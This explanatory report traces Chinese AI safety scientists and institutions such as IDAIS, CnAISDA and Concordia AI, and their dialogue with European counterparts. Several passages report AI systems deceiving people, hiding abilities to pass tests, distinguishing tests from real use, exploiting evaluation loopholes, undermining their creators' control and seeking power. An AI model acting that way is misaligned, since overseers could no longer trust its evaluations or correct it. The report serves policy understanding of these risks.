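# Chinese AI safety scientists and institutions in dialogue with European counterparts

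## The Chinese scientists and the bodies they work through

A small group of senior Chinese scientists and policy scholars has warned for several years that the most advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. They discuss the danger with colleagues abroad, including in the European Union, Britain and Switzerland. The best known are Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu; Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy; and Fu Ying, a retired diplomat. Yao and Zhang helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and foreign scientists that began in 2023, each ending in a signed statement. In February 2025 members of the group launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions. Concordia AI, a separate organisation in Beijing, researches the same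 risks and brings Chinese and foreign experts together.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risk is large-scale harm from such models, either through misuse, such as for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or through loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that tests advanced models, does safety research or represents its country on AI risk. Track II dialogue means talks between experts who have no official authority to negotiate, though their governments often know of the talks.

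The term "AI safety" can be ambiguous in a Chinese setting because the Mandarin word *anquan* means both safety and security, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains. Chinese officials have often used the word for concerns far from frontier risk. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, require companies to assess the safety of their systems, mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of the answers.

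### The people and their access to the state

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He left the United States for Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004 and now heads its School of Artificial Intelligence and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. The institute is home to the Yao Class, an undergraduate programme that supplies talent to leading Chinese AI start-ups. In June 2024 President Xi Jinping replied to a letter from Yao. According to *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), published by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi acknowledged Yao's achievements in teaching and science and encouraged him to do more for talent and innovation. Mo and Yan (2024), in *Xi urges more contributions to education*, gave the purpose as national self-reliance in science and technology.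 The letter is good evidence of Yao's standing with the leadership, but it doesn't show that Xi consults him about AI risk.

Before joining Tsinghua, Zhang Ya-Qin spent 16 years as a Microsoft executive, including a period as chairman of Microsoft China, and was president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019. He is now a chair professor and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and sits on the boards of four public companies. His known links to the state are mostly honours. He is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and holds the Chinese Government Friendship Award, the state's highest prize for foreign experts. His working ties are with companies that build AI models. The Institute for AI Industry Research (2025) reported joint research with ByteDance and DeepSeek in the first half of 2025. Zhang and Yao founded IDAIS with the Canadian computer scientist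 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Institute for AI Industry Research's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

Xue Lan has the most direct access to government. He is dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's college for international master's students. His biography there lists him as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. Both posts let him advise ministers but give him no power to decide. He also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which studies AI policy in China and abroad and organises conferences with foreign experts. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and is a non-resident fellow of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Pekingnology (2026) translated a July 2026 interview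 in which he discussed AI risk with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

Fu Ying's access comes from her career in diplomacy. She was ambassador to the United Kingdom from 2007 to 2009 and then, until 2013, vice minister of foreign affairs, first for Europe and later for Asia, according to the Paris Peace Forum. She chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, from 2013 to 2018 and was its vice-chair until 2023. At Tsinghua she is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held 14 rounds of Track II dialogue on AI and security with Brookings since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That dialogue is with Americans, but she has deeper experience of European governments than anyone else in the group.

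Zeng Yi, the most prominent member outside Tsinghua, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He sits on the national AI governance committee that Xue chairs, and served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which acts as an AISI for the city of Beijing. In March 2026 he chaired a symposium there on frontier AI and its risks with more than 50 Chinese and foreign experts, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), whose AI committee he co-chairs.

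Four of the five scientists are at Tsinghua University. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study that draws on dozens of interviews, gives the fullest explanation. Chinese leaders get many of their policy ideas from academics, and Tsinghua is the country's pre-eminent university for science and engineering. American educators influenced its founding, and it has kept wide partnerships abroad, so its professors can carry ideas into and out of China. It is also close to industry. The Wire China (2026) calls it the institution behind Zhipu AI, a leading model developer, and many other start-ups. University presidents in China are generally party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. Tsinghua's professors are therefore well placed to be heard, but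 their closeness to government and industry makes it hard for them to press for anything that would plainly slow the industry down.

### From ethical norms to Bletchley

Chinese scientists were voicing concern about catastrophic AI risk by the late 2010s, and in 2019 Fu led the drafting of principles calling for AI to be safe and controllable. The idea first gained real weight in policy in 2021, when the national committee, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms for AI that included keeping it always under human control. In May 2023 Zeng and other leading Chinese academics and industry figures joined scientists from around the world in signing a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first IDAIS meeting took place in Oxford that October. In November 2023 the British government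 invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, over fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, and China signed the summit's declaration on catastrophic harm from frontier AI alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Britain and the United States also announced the first two AISIs at the summit. Singer and colleagues trace the Chinese group's wish for an institute of its own to this moment.

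### How CnAISDA came about

Fifteen months passed before they had an AISI. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark led to discussion of a Chinese AISI. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee set the goal of a system for supervising and regulating AI safety, without specifying the risks. By then several Chinese bodies were already doing some of an AISI's work, as IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* shows, and more than one wanted to be recognised as China's AISI. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. New institutes with AISI-like names opened in Shanghai in July and in Beijing in September. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese AISI also appeared, and in September Zeng showed an audience at the United Nations a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety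 Research Network".

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the European Union, France and the United Kingdom, but not China, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or whether Beijing had not settled on a candidate in time.

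The China AI Development and Safety Association appeared in Paris on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit, which France hosted with India. Two of its members head the bodies that organised the event: Xue leads I-AIIG, and Yao leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xue chaired, and Yao gave the keynote. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), more than 60 experts took part. The only European institutions on the report's list of participants are the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, and it mentions no European government or EU body. Much of the programme concerned development rather than danger. One speaker, from a laboratory of the industry ministry, described uses of AI in farming, commerce and health care. The organisers circulated a six-point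 initiative for international cooperation. Fu also presented the association to foreigners at another Paris event and in a Hong Kong newspaper.

CnAISDA has eight founding members. The three academic members are Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works. The three state-backed laboratories are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are think tanks under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The new Beijing and Shanghai institutes from the previous year's contest are not founding members, though Zeng is among the association's leading figures.

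CCID is an unusual member of the coalition because it had played little part in international AI policy, and much of its work is support for industry bodies such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues guess that it either provides administrative help or is there to argue for development against the members who care most about safety. They think a coalition suited the government because it did not have to choose among rival institutions. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so the form alone does not show that China is less serious.

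The network's Chinese name, *Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo*, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The usual English version puts safety before development and calls the network an association. Singer and colleagues interpret the reversal as an effort to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. They may be right, because balancing development and security is one of Xi's core themes. But loose translation would explain some of the differences just as well, since I-AIIG's English account of the launch uses both word orders and Fu wrote "Network" where the website has "Association".

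### Government ties, staff and money

The founders have said from the start that CnAISDA has the government's support and represents China in dealings with other AISIs. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted at the launch that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association. By October 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, had done so, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). This endorsement shows that the state approves of CnAISDA, but not which ministry, if any, directs the association or has to listen to it.

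CnAISDA differs most from its British counterpart in resources. Singer and colleagues reported in June 2025 that the UK institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute that year, started with a budget of about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. It is part of the government and tests frontier models itself. Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. They concluded that it was a platform for engagement abroad and was not yet equipped to do significant research, testing or policy work itself.

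CnAISDA has since acted mainly as a host. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held every July in Shanghai with central government backing, it ran the conference's first plenary session on AI safety in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In March 2026 experts from the association joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which co-organises IDAIS, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026).

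On 18 July 2026, again during WAIC, it held a closed-door evening on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that the guests included members of British and Dutch delegations and science officials from foreign embassies, but does not specify whether the members of those delegations represented their governments. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scheme for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are.

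Staff at the member institutions do the technical work behind the association. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy all tested models before CnAISDA existed. The July 2026 account includes a promise of more research on evaluation but no figures for staff or budget, and it still describes CnAISDA as a collaborative network. The association is a recognised first point of contact, but a foreign institute that wants to run joint tests would probably have to arrange them with one of the members.

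### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, founded by Brian Tse, publishes research on Chinese AI safety policy, tests models for frontier risks, and convenes experts. Elsewhere, different organisations often do these three kinds of work. Concordia AI is not a member of CnAISDA. Its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is one of the main ways foreigners follow the subject. In July 2026 Concordia AI released the latest edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* and the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks how risky leading models are. It also hosted a forum at WAIC where Xue spoke alongside Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

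Concordia AI's closest institutional partner in China appears to be the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the two published a framework for how developers should monitor and manage frontier risks, and an analysis that applies it to Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the British government's institute. Concordia AI presents its monitoring platform as an independent evaluation of the industry. The front page of its newsletter credits individual writers but lists no funders. Because Concordia AI works so closely with a state-backed developer, the source of its funding bears on how independent it can be.

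## What they say about the dangers of advanced AI and what they propose

Members of the group publicly defend two positions. The scientists' position, set out in the IDAIS statements, is that AI may escape human control and that states must agree on limits. The institutional position, put forward by Xue and Fu and represented abroad by CnAISDA, is that the United Nations should have the central role, safety and development should be treated as one task, and poorer countries should receive help. The same people often hold both. Xue and Fu have signed IDAIS statements, and Yao, who signed all five, gave the keynote at CnAISDA's launch.

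### Why the scientists are worried

In June 2025, Yao warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. Deception matters because developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and a model that hid its abilities could pass the tests. His remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI.

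Zeng has gone further, telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He has also said that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would see humans as humans see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with Xue and the American senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that people have no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. Xue complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

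At the first IDAIS meeting, Zhang called it crucial for governments and AI companies to invest heavily in frontier safety research and engineering, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). (CHAI is Russell's research group at Berkeley.) Companies can accept that request more easily than a limit on what they build, though Zhang has also endorsed such limits.

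### Oxford and Beijing: the red lines

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The signatories wrote that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They also warned that people could already get round developers' safety filters easily, and that frontier systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction.

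The signatories addressed most of their demands to governments. They wanted states to monitor large data centres and make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. Independent auditors would check developers' information security and the safety of their models. The signatories also wanted red lines, which are things that AI systems must never do, whatever the benefit. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once. Before releasing a model, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross these lines, and for the most advanced models they would have to do so during training as well. The signatories wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the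 same proportion.

The Oxford text left the red lines undefined. The scientists proposed five at their next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy itself, improve itself or create systems of similar or greater ability unless people expressly approve and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
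- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

Three of the five lines prohibit an ability, so a system would cross them by having that ability, even if it never used it. The last line protects the other four, because regulators could not enforce them against a system that hid what it could do. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot open to interpretation. The signatories recognised this and asked for ways to measure each line before any system came near it.

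They also proposed that international auditors judge whether a country's rules met a global standard, and that access to global markets depend on the result. They repeated the one-third spending target, this time for both developers and government funders. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by FAR.AI, the American non-profit that then housed the organisers.

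### Venice: how to enforce them

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the most detailed plan from the first three meetings.

The first proposal is for emergency preparedness. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure every state adopted minimum measures: registration of models, disclosure, and "tripwires" that set off an agreed response. The authorities would also draw up a global contingency plan for a severe incident.

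For developers, the signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may cross or come close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved it. The signatories wanted more than tests because tests give only a rough understanding of a model. They also wanted monitoring after release, with automatic checks that could shut a system down if someone used it in conditions it was not designed for.

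The third part of the plan, verification, would let states check the claims of developers and eventually of one another. Possible methods include independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Without verification, a government that accepted limits would have to trust its rivals to keep them. The signatories pointed out that trusted verification had made international agreements possible in earlier periods of tension. Much of the technology did not yet exist, so they asked governments and philanthropists to pay for research on it. They also asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

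The Venice text calls for global research funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development, but it sets no fixed target. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels printed a version with a target of one third. He edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting, so he was probably working from an earlier draft. If so, the signatories dropped the figure late in the drafting.

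### Shanghai and London: from deception to cyberattacks

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists returned to loss of control, this time with examples as evidence. They wrote that some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, reported their inference that systems more intelligent than people might escape control, or that criminals might exploit them, with catastrophic results.

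IDAIS lists three demands. Governments should require developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, attack them in trials to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. The international community should set "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. This demand combines the red lines from Beijing with the work on verification from Venice. Researchers should also find ways to make systems safe from the start, instead of adding safeguards later.

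The London meeting of April 2026 dealt instead with attacks by people using AI. The Institute for AI Industry Research published the meeting's statement in full. The signatories expected that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They said frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They thought some damage was now likely, so the remaining aim was to keep it from reaching the scale of a whole society.

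Most of the cyber measures resemble ordinary security policy. Governments should harden critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to test frontier models, and share signs of attacks across borders. Developers should give vetted defenders early access so they can fix weaknesses before wider release, and should check the identity of users of the most capable models. A more far-reaching proposal is for governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and delay release, and to write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary commitments alone. Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot recall them.

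The signatories thought biological misuse was following more slowly. Frontier systems now did better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab, though they had done much worse two years earlier. By mid-2025 they could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The signatories asked developers of closed models to strengthen refusals and monitoring. For open-weight models they proposed removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, but admitted that this would only slow the spread. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

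Between 2023 and 2026 the emphasis moved unevenly from loss of control towards misuse. The Oxford text already covered misuse, the Shanghai text was mostly about control, and the London signatories still named loss of control as a future danger. Timing and remedies changed more. In Oxford the scientists wrote of the coming decades and wanted operators to shut down any system that crossed a red line. In London they wrote of the coming year and asked for defences, restricted access and delay. The London text does not mention red lines, although its description of what frontier systems could do suggests that some had reached or nearly reached the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Attacks by criminals and terrorists are probably also easier for rival governments to discuss, since neither the United States nor China gains from them.

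### Who signed

Yao is the only Chinese scientist confirmed on all five lists. The names in the table below come from CHAI for Oxford and from the IDAIS website for Beijing and Venice. For Shanghai, Gu confirms Yao and the IDAIS website confirms Fu, while the other names come from a copy of the IDAIS website. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang but no European signatory. For meetings after the first, the table leaves out the organisers' staff.

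| Meeting | Chinese signatories | Signatories from European institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang (Beijing Academy of AI) | Sana Khareghani (King's College London), Elizabeth Seger and Fynn Heide (Centre for the Governance of AI), Yang-Hui He (London Institute), Chen Xin (ETH Zurich) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng, Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of AI), Yang Yaodong (Peking University), Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian (China Broadband Capital) | Robert Trager and Toby Ord (Oxford) |
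| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, probably Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang HongJiang, Wang, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie (Zhipu AI), He Tianxing (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute), Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Mary Robinson, Sebastian Hallensleben, Trager, Chen |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Fu; on the copied list also Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Brian Tse (Concordia AI), Wei Kai (CAICT) and others | On the copied list: Trager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Cambridge), Chen |
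| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | None named |

The IDAIS website's profile of Zhang Ya-Qin marks him as a signatory in Venice, but the copy of the site omits him from the Venice list. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) places him at the meeting in person, while Fu, Xue and Zeng took part remotely. The omission is more likely to be an error, since he was a founder of the series and the profile is the organisers' own.

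The Venice meeting drew the most prominent Europeans. Robinson is a former president of Ireland and a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Hallensleben chaired the joint committee on AI of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, which write standards that support EU law but are not EU institutions. No serving official of an EU institution or a European government appears on the lists for the first four meetings. But a senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, so the format does not exclude governments.

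Chinese companies are better represented than European ones. In Beijing, the head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research both signed on to red lines that would apply to their own products, though their signatures do not bind either company.

### Xue, Fu and CnAISDA

Xue said at CnAISDA's launch that the association exists to implement the Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In it, the government asks countries to give development and security equal weight, and asks anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the government also supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI.

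Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, argued at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that safety makes faster progress possible. Concordia AI reported that he compared AI development to driving on a motorway, where a driver who cannot rely on the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. He also praised the UN's record on nuclear and biological governance and wanted the UN to play a similar role for AI. At the Paris launch, the Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing made a similar argument, saying that security should create good conditions for innovation and that nobody should use it as an excuse to sacrifice development. The IDAIS signatories agree that AI could bring great benefits, but they also want someone to have the power to stop a model.

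Fu's view of the danger is close to the scientists'. In Paris she divided Chinese concerns into two levels, according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). The first is the risk from using AI in fields such as finance, medicine and city management. The second, as Concordia AI reported, is future risk at a time of "technological explosion". She proposes diplomacy as the remedy. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), she complained that some countries were trying to shut down collaborative platforms just when the world needed them. She has also said that China and the United States will find a way to keep AI under control if they work together, which gives the two powers a larger role than the UN-centred formula suggests.

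CnAISDA's six-point initiative, circulated by the organisers in Paris, is part of this institutional view. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, said its purpose was to strengthen international cooperation on AI safety and "inclusive development". The Institute for AI International Governance does not list the six points in its account of the event, so the speeches are the better guide to what the association wanted. The event's theme was progress in AI and its applications, and one aim was to bridge the "AI divide" between countries that benefit from the technology and countries that do not. Yao proposed a standing dialogue between developing countries, developed countries and those with leading AI capabilities. He also suggested that students and scholars from poorer countries go to more advanced ones to learn, and asked the media to carry more voices from the third world.

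Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, one of the foreign speakers, thought the UN crucial for spreading AI's benefits but limited in handling the dangers. He argued that preventing loss of control depends more on coordination among the major countries with the most advanced technology. The IDAIS scientists lean the same way. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts never mention the UN, and in London the signatories gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. A small group could probably agree faster, but poorer countries would then live under rules they had no part in making.

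Both sides want international cooperation on safety that political rivalry does not interrupt, and both want AI's benefits to reach more people. But development is a much smaller part of the IDAIS texts. The Beijing signatories wanted broad access to the benefits of AI, and those in London asked for attention to regions with weak biosecurity because gaps there endanger everyone. Neither text contains anything like Yao's plan for students and scholars.

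The two approaches differ most over enforcement. In July 2025, at a meeting that CnAISDA hosted, several of its members released a framework of safety commitments for Chinese companies. It builds on pledges that 17 firms made in December 2024 to set up safety teams, test their models and accept outside oversight. The new version added commitments on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks (Wang, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*). The 2024 pledges were voluntary, with no binding enforcement. By contrast, the Beijing red-lines text, which Xue and Fu both signed, would let international auditors judge a country's AI rules and would make the country's access to world markets depend on their findings. The account of CnAISDA's launch includes no such penalty, which would be hard to reconcile with the Chinese government's emphasis on sovereignty.

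## Where they meet Europeans

Three of the five IDAIS meetings took place in Europe, and CnAISDA first appeared in public in Paris. The group's other contacts with Europeans have mostly been through a series of expert talks on military AI and two international scientific reports. The British government and the EU have also held official talks on AI with the Chinese government, but the published accounts name none of the Chinese scientists as participants.

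### The China–Europe talks on military AI

CISS, Fu's centre at Tsinghua, held four rounds of Track II talks with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Its partner was the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a private organisation in Geneva that mediates in armed conflicts and has worked in China since 2008.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) in Geneva had earlier run a two-year consultation that brought Chinese and American academics and former officials together with a delegation from Europe and Latin America. The consultation produced a draft *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. At a planning meeting in October 2023, HD's representatives argued for a new dialogue on military uses of AI (CISS, 2023), so the military focus came at least partly from HD.

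In the first round, in early 2024, participants classified the security risks of AI and looked for shared concerns. The second round, held online on 13 May 2024, dealt with decision-support systems, software that analyses data and advises military commanders, and with how their advice could unintentionally escalate a conflict. According to CISS (2024), the Chinese participants came from universities, a Shanghai think tank and the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army. The Europeans came from the universities of Leiden and Amsterdam, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, a government body. CISS called the talks a "China-EU" dialogue at the time, but its list of participating institutions includes no EU body.

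Participants worked through scenarios on land and at sea. In the maritime one, a decision-support system misidentifies a civilian ship. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) lists the weak points that worried the experts. Together, these could turn a software error into a crisis. The training data may be poor or biased, so the system labels a fishing boat, for example, as a threat. Better data would help with this step but not with the later ones. An officer who is short of time and used to trusting the software accepts the label (automation bias). The navy acts against the boat, and the boat's home country has to judge whether the act was deliberate. Agencies and countries have no standard procedure for contacting each other after such an incident, so both sides may prepare to respond before anyone has explained the mistake.

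At the third round, in Seoul on 8 September 2024, participants discussed the causes of accidents and miscalculation in more depth, then turned to weapons. The Chinese guests included two former researchers from the National Defence University, according to CISS (2024). Experts from both sides thought AI weapons might change how armies fight but would not change the basic principles of the laws of war. They wanted clear rules on who is responsible for what such a weapon does, stricter standards for identifying targets, and a person involved in the decision to strike.

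More than 30 scholars attended the fourth round, in Munich on 12 February 2025, the day after CnAISDA's launch. CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three sessions. The first was about AI in current conflicts. Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law at the University of Edinburgh, and Li Qiang, a Chinese specialist in military law, opened the second, on confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce the risk of misreading each other.

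Only the last session was on AI safety. Xue spoke there with the law professor Shen Weixing, who had also spoken in Paris. Participants compared Chinese and European safety measures and discussed whether the two sides could develop shared standards. CISS did not report what either speaker said, so it is unclear whether loss of control of frontier models came up.

The confidence-building measures in the 2026 summary fit the ship scenario fairly well. The experts wanted to begin with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, and with misunderstandings caused by each side knowing little about the other's technology. They also wanted countries to exchange information and promptly report incidents and serious technical weaknesses to each other. Elsewhere in the summary, they recommended slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to intervene. But the measures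 are general, and the experts did not propose a particular hotline or date, or suggest which governments should go first.

They also recommended more rounds, with observers from defence and foreign policy institutions, which suggests that such officials had not regularly attended. CISS posted the summary in June 2026, sixteen months after the Munich meeting. The Chinese edition is titled an interim report, so the hosts probably mean to continue, though no fifth round is on record.

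### Two scientific reports

Members of the group work more directly with Europeans on frontier risk when they write scientific reports. Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. Bengio chairs it, and the British government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

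Yao and Zhang are among the report's senior advisers, researchers who review drafts. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belongs to the writing group. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to a separate advisory panel. China, the EU, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland have nominees on it, making it one of the few bodies in which the Chinese state and EU institutions both have a formal part in work on frontier risk. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers make no policy recommendations and have full discretion over the content, so Yao and Zhang's role as advisers does not mean they agree with all of it.

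One of the report's findings supports Yao's warning about deception. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The second document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), came out of a meeting of scientists that Singapore's government held in May 2026, following one in April 2025. Its 14-member steering committee included Yao, Zhang, Xue, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. No member is listed under a European institution. Concordia AI also provided one of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, and two members of the secretariat. Xue and Zhang had already served on the expert committee that drafted the 2025 edition, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

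Europeans are more prominent in the *International AI Safety Report*. The table below gives the main contributors to each document from European institutions.

| Role | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *Singapore Consensus 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Lead writers | Carina Prunkl (Inria, France) | Sören Mindermann (Cambridge) |
| Chapter leads and core writers | Maksym Andriushchenko (ELLIS Institute Tübingen), Ben Bucknall (Oxford), Malcolm Murray (SaferAI), Philip Fox (KIRA Center) | None in this role |
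| Senior advisers | Fredrik Heintz (Linköping), Nick Jennings (Loughborough), Susan Leavy (University College Dublin), Helen Margetts (Oxford), John McDermid (York), Gopal Ramchurn (Responsible AI UK), Bernhard Schölkopf (ELLIS Institute Tübingen), Gaël Varoquaux (Inria) | None in this role |
| Other writers and contributors | Tiancheng Hu (Cambridge), Vasilios Mavroudis (Alan Turing Institute), Richard Moulange (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Patricia Paskov (Oxford), Elizabeth Seger (Demos), Charlotte Stix (Apollo Research), Lucia Velasco (Maastricht) and others | Bucknall, Fazl Barez and James Petrie (Oxford), Alan Chan (GovAI), Fabien Le Voyer (Inria), Murray and Henry Papadatos (SaferAI), Julia Chen and Renata Dwan (Simon Institute), Neil Davison (HD) and others |
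| Staff of public authorities | Nine staff of the UK AI Security Institute, as part of the secretariat | Kat Lyness (UK AI Security Institute), Lisa Soder (EU AI Office) |

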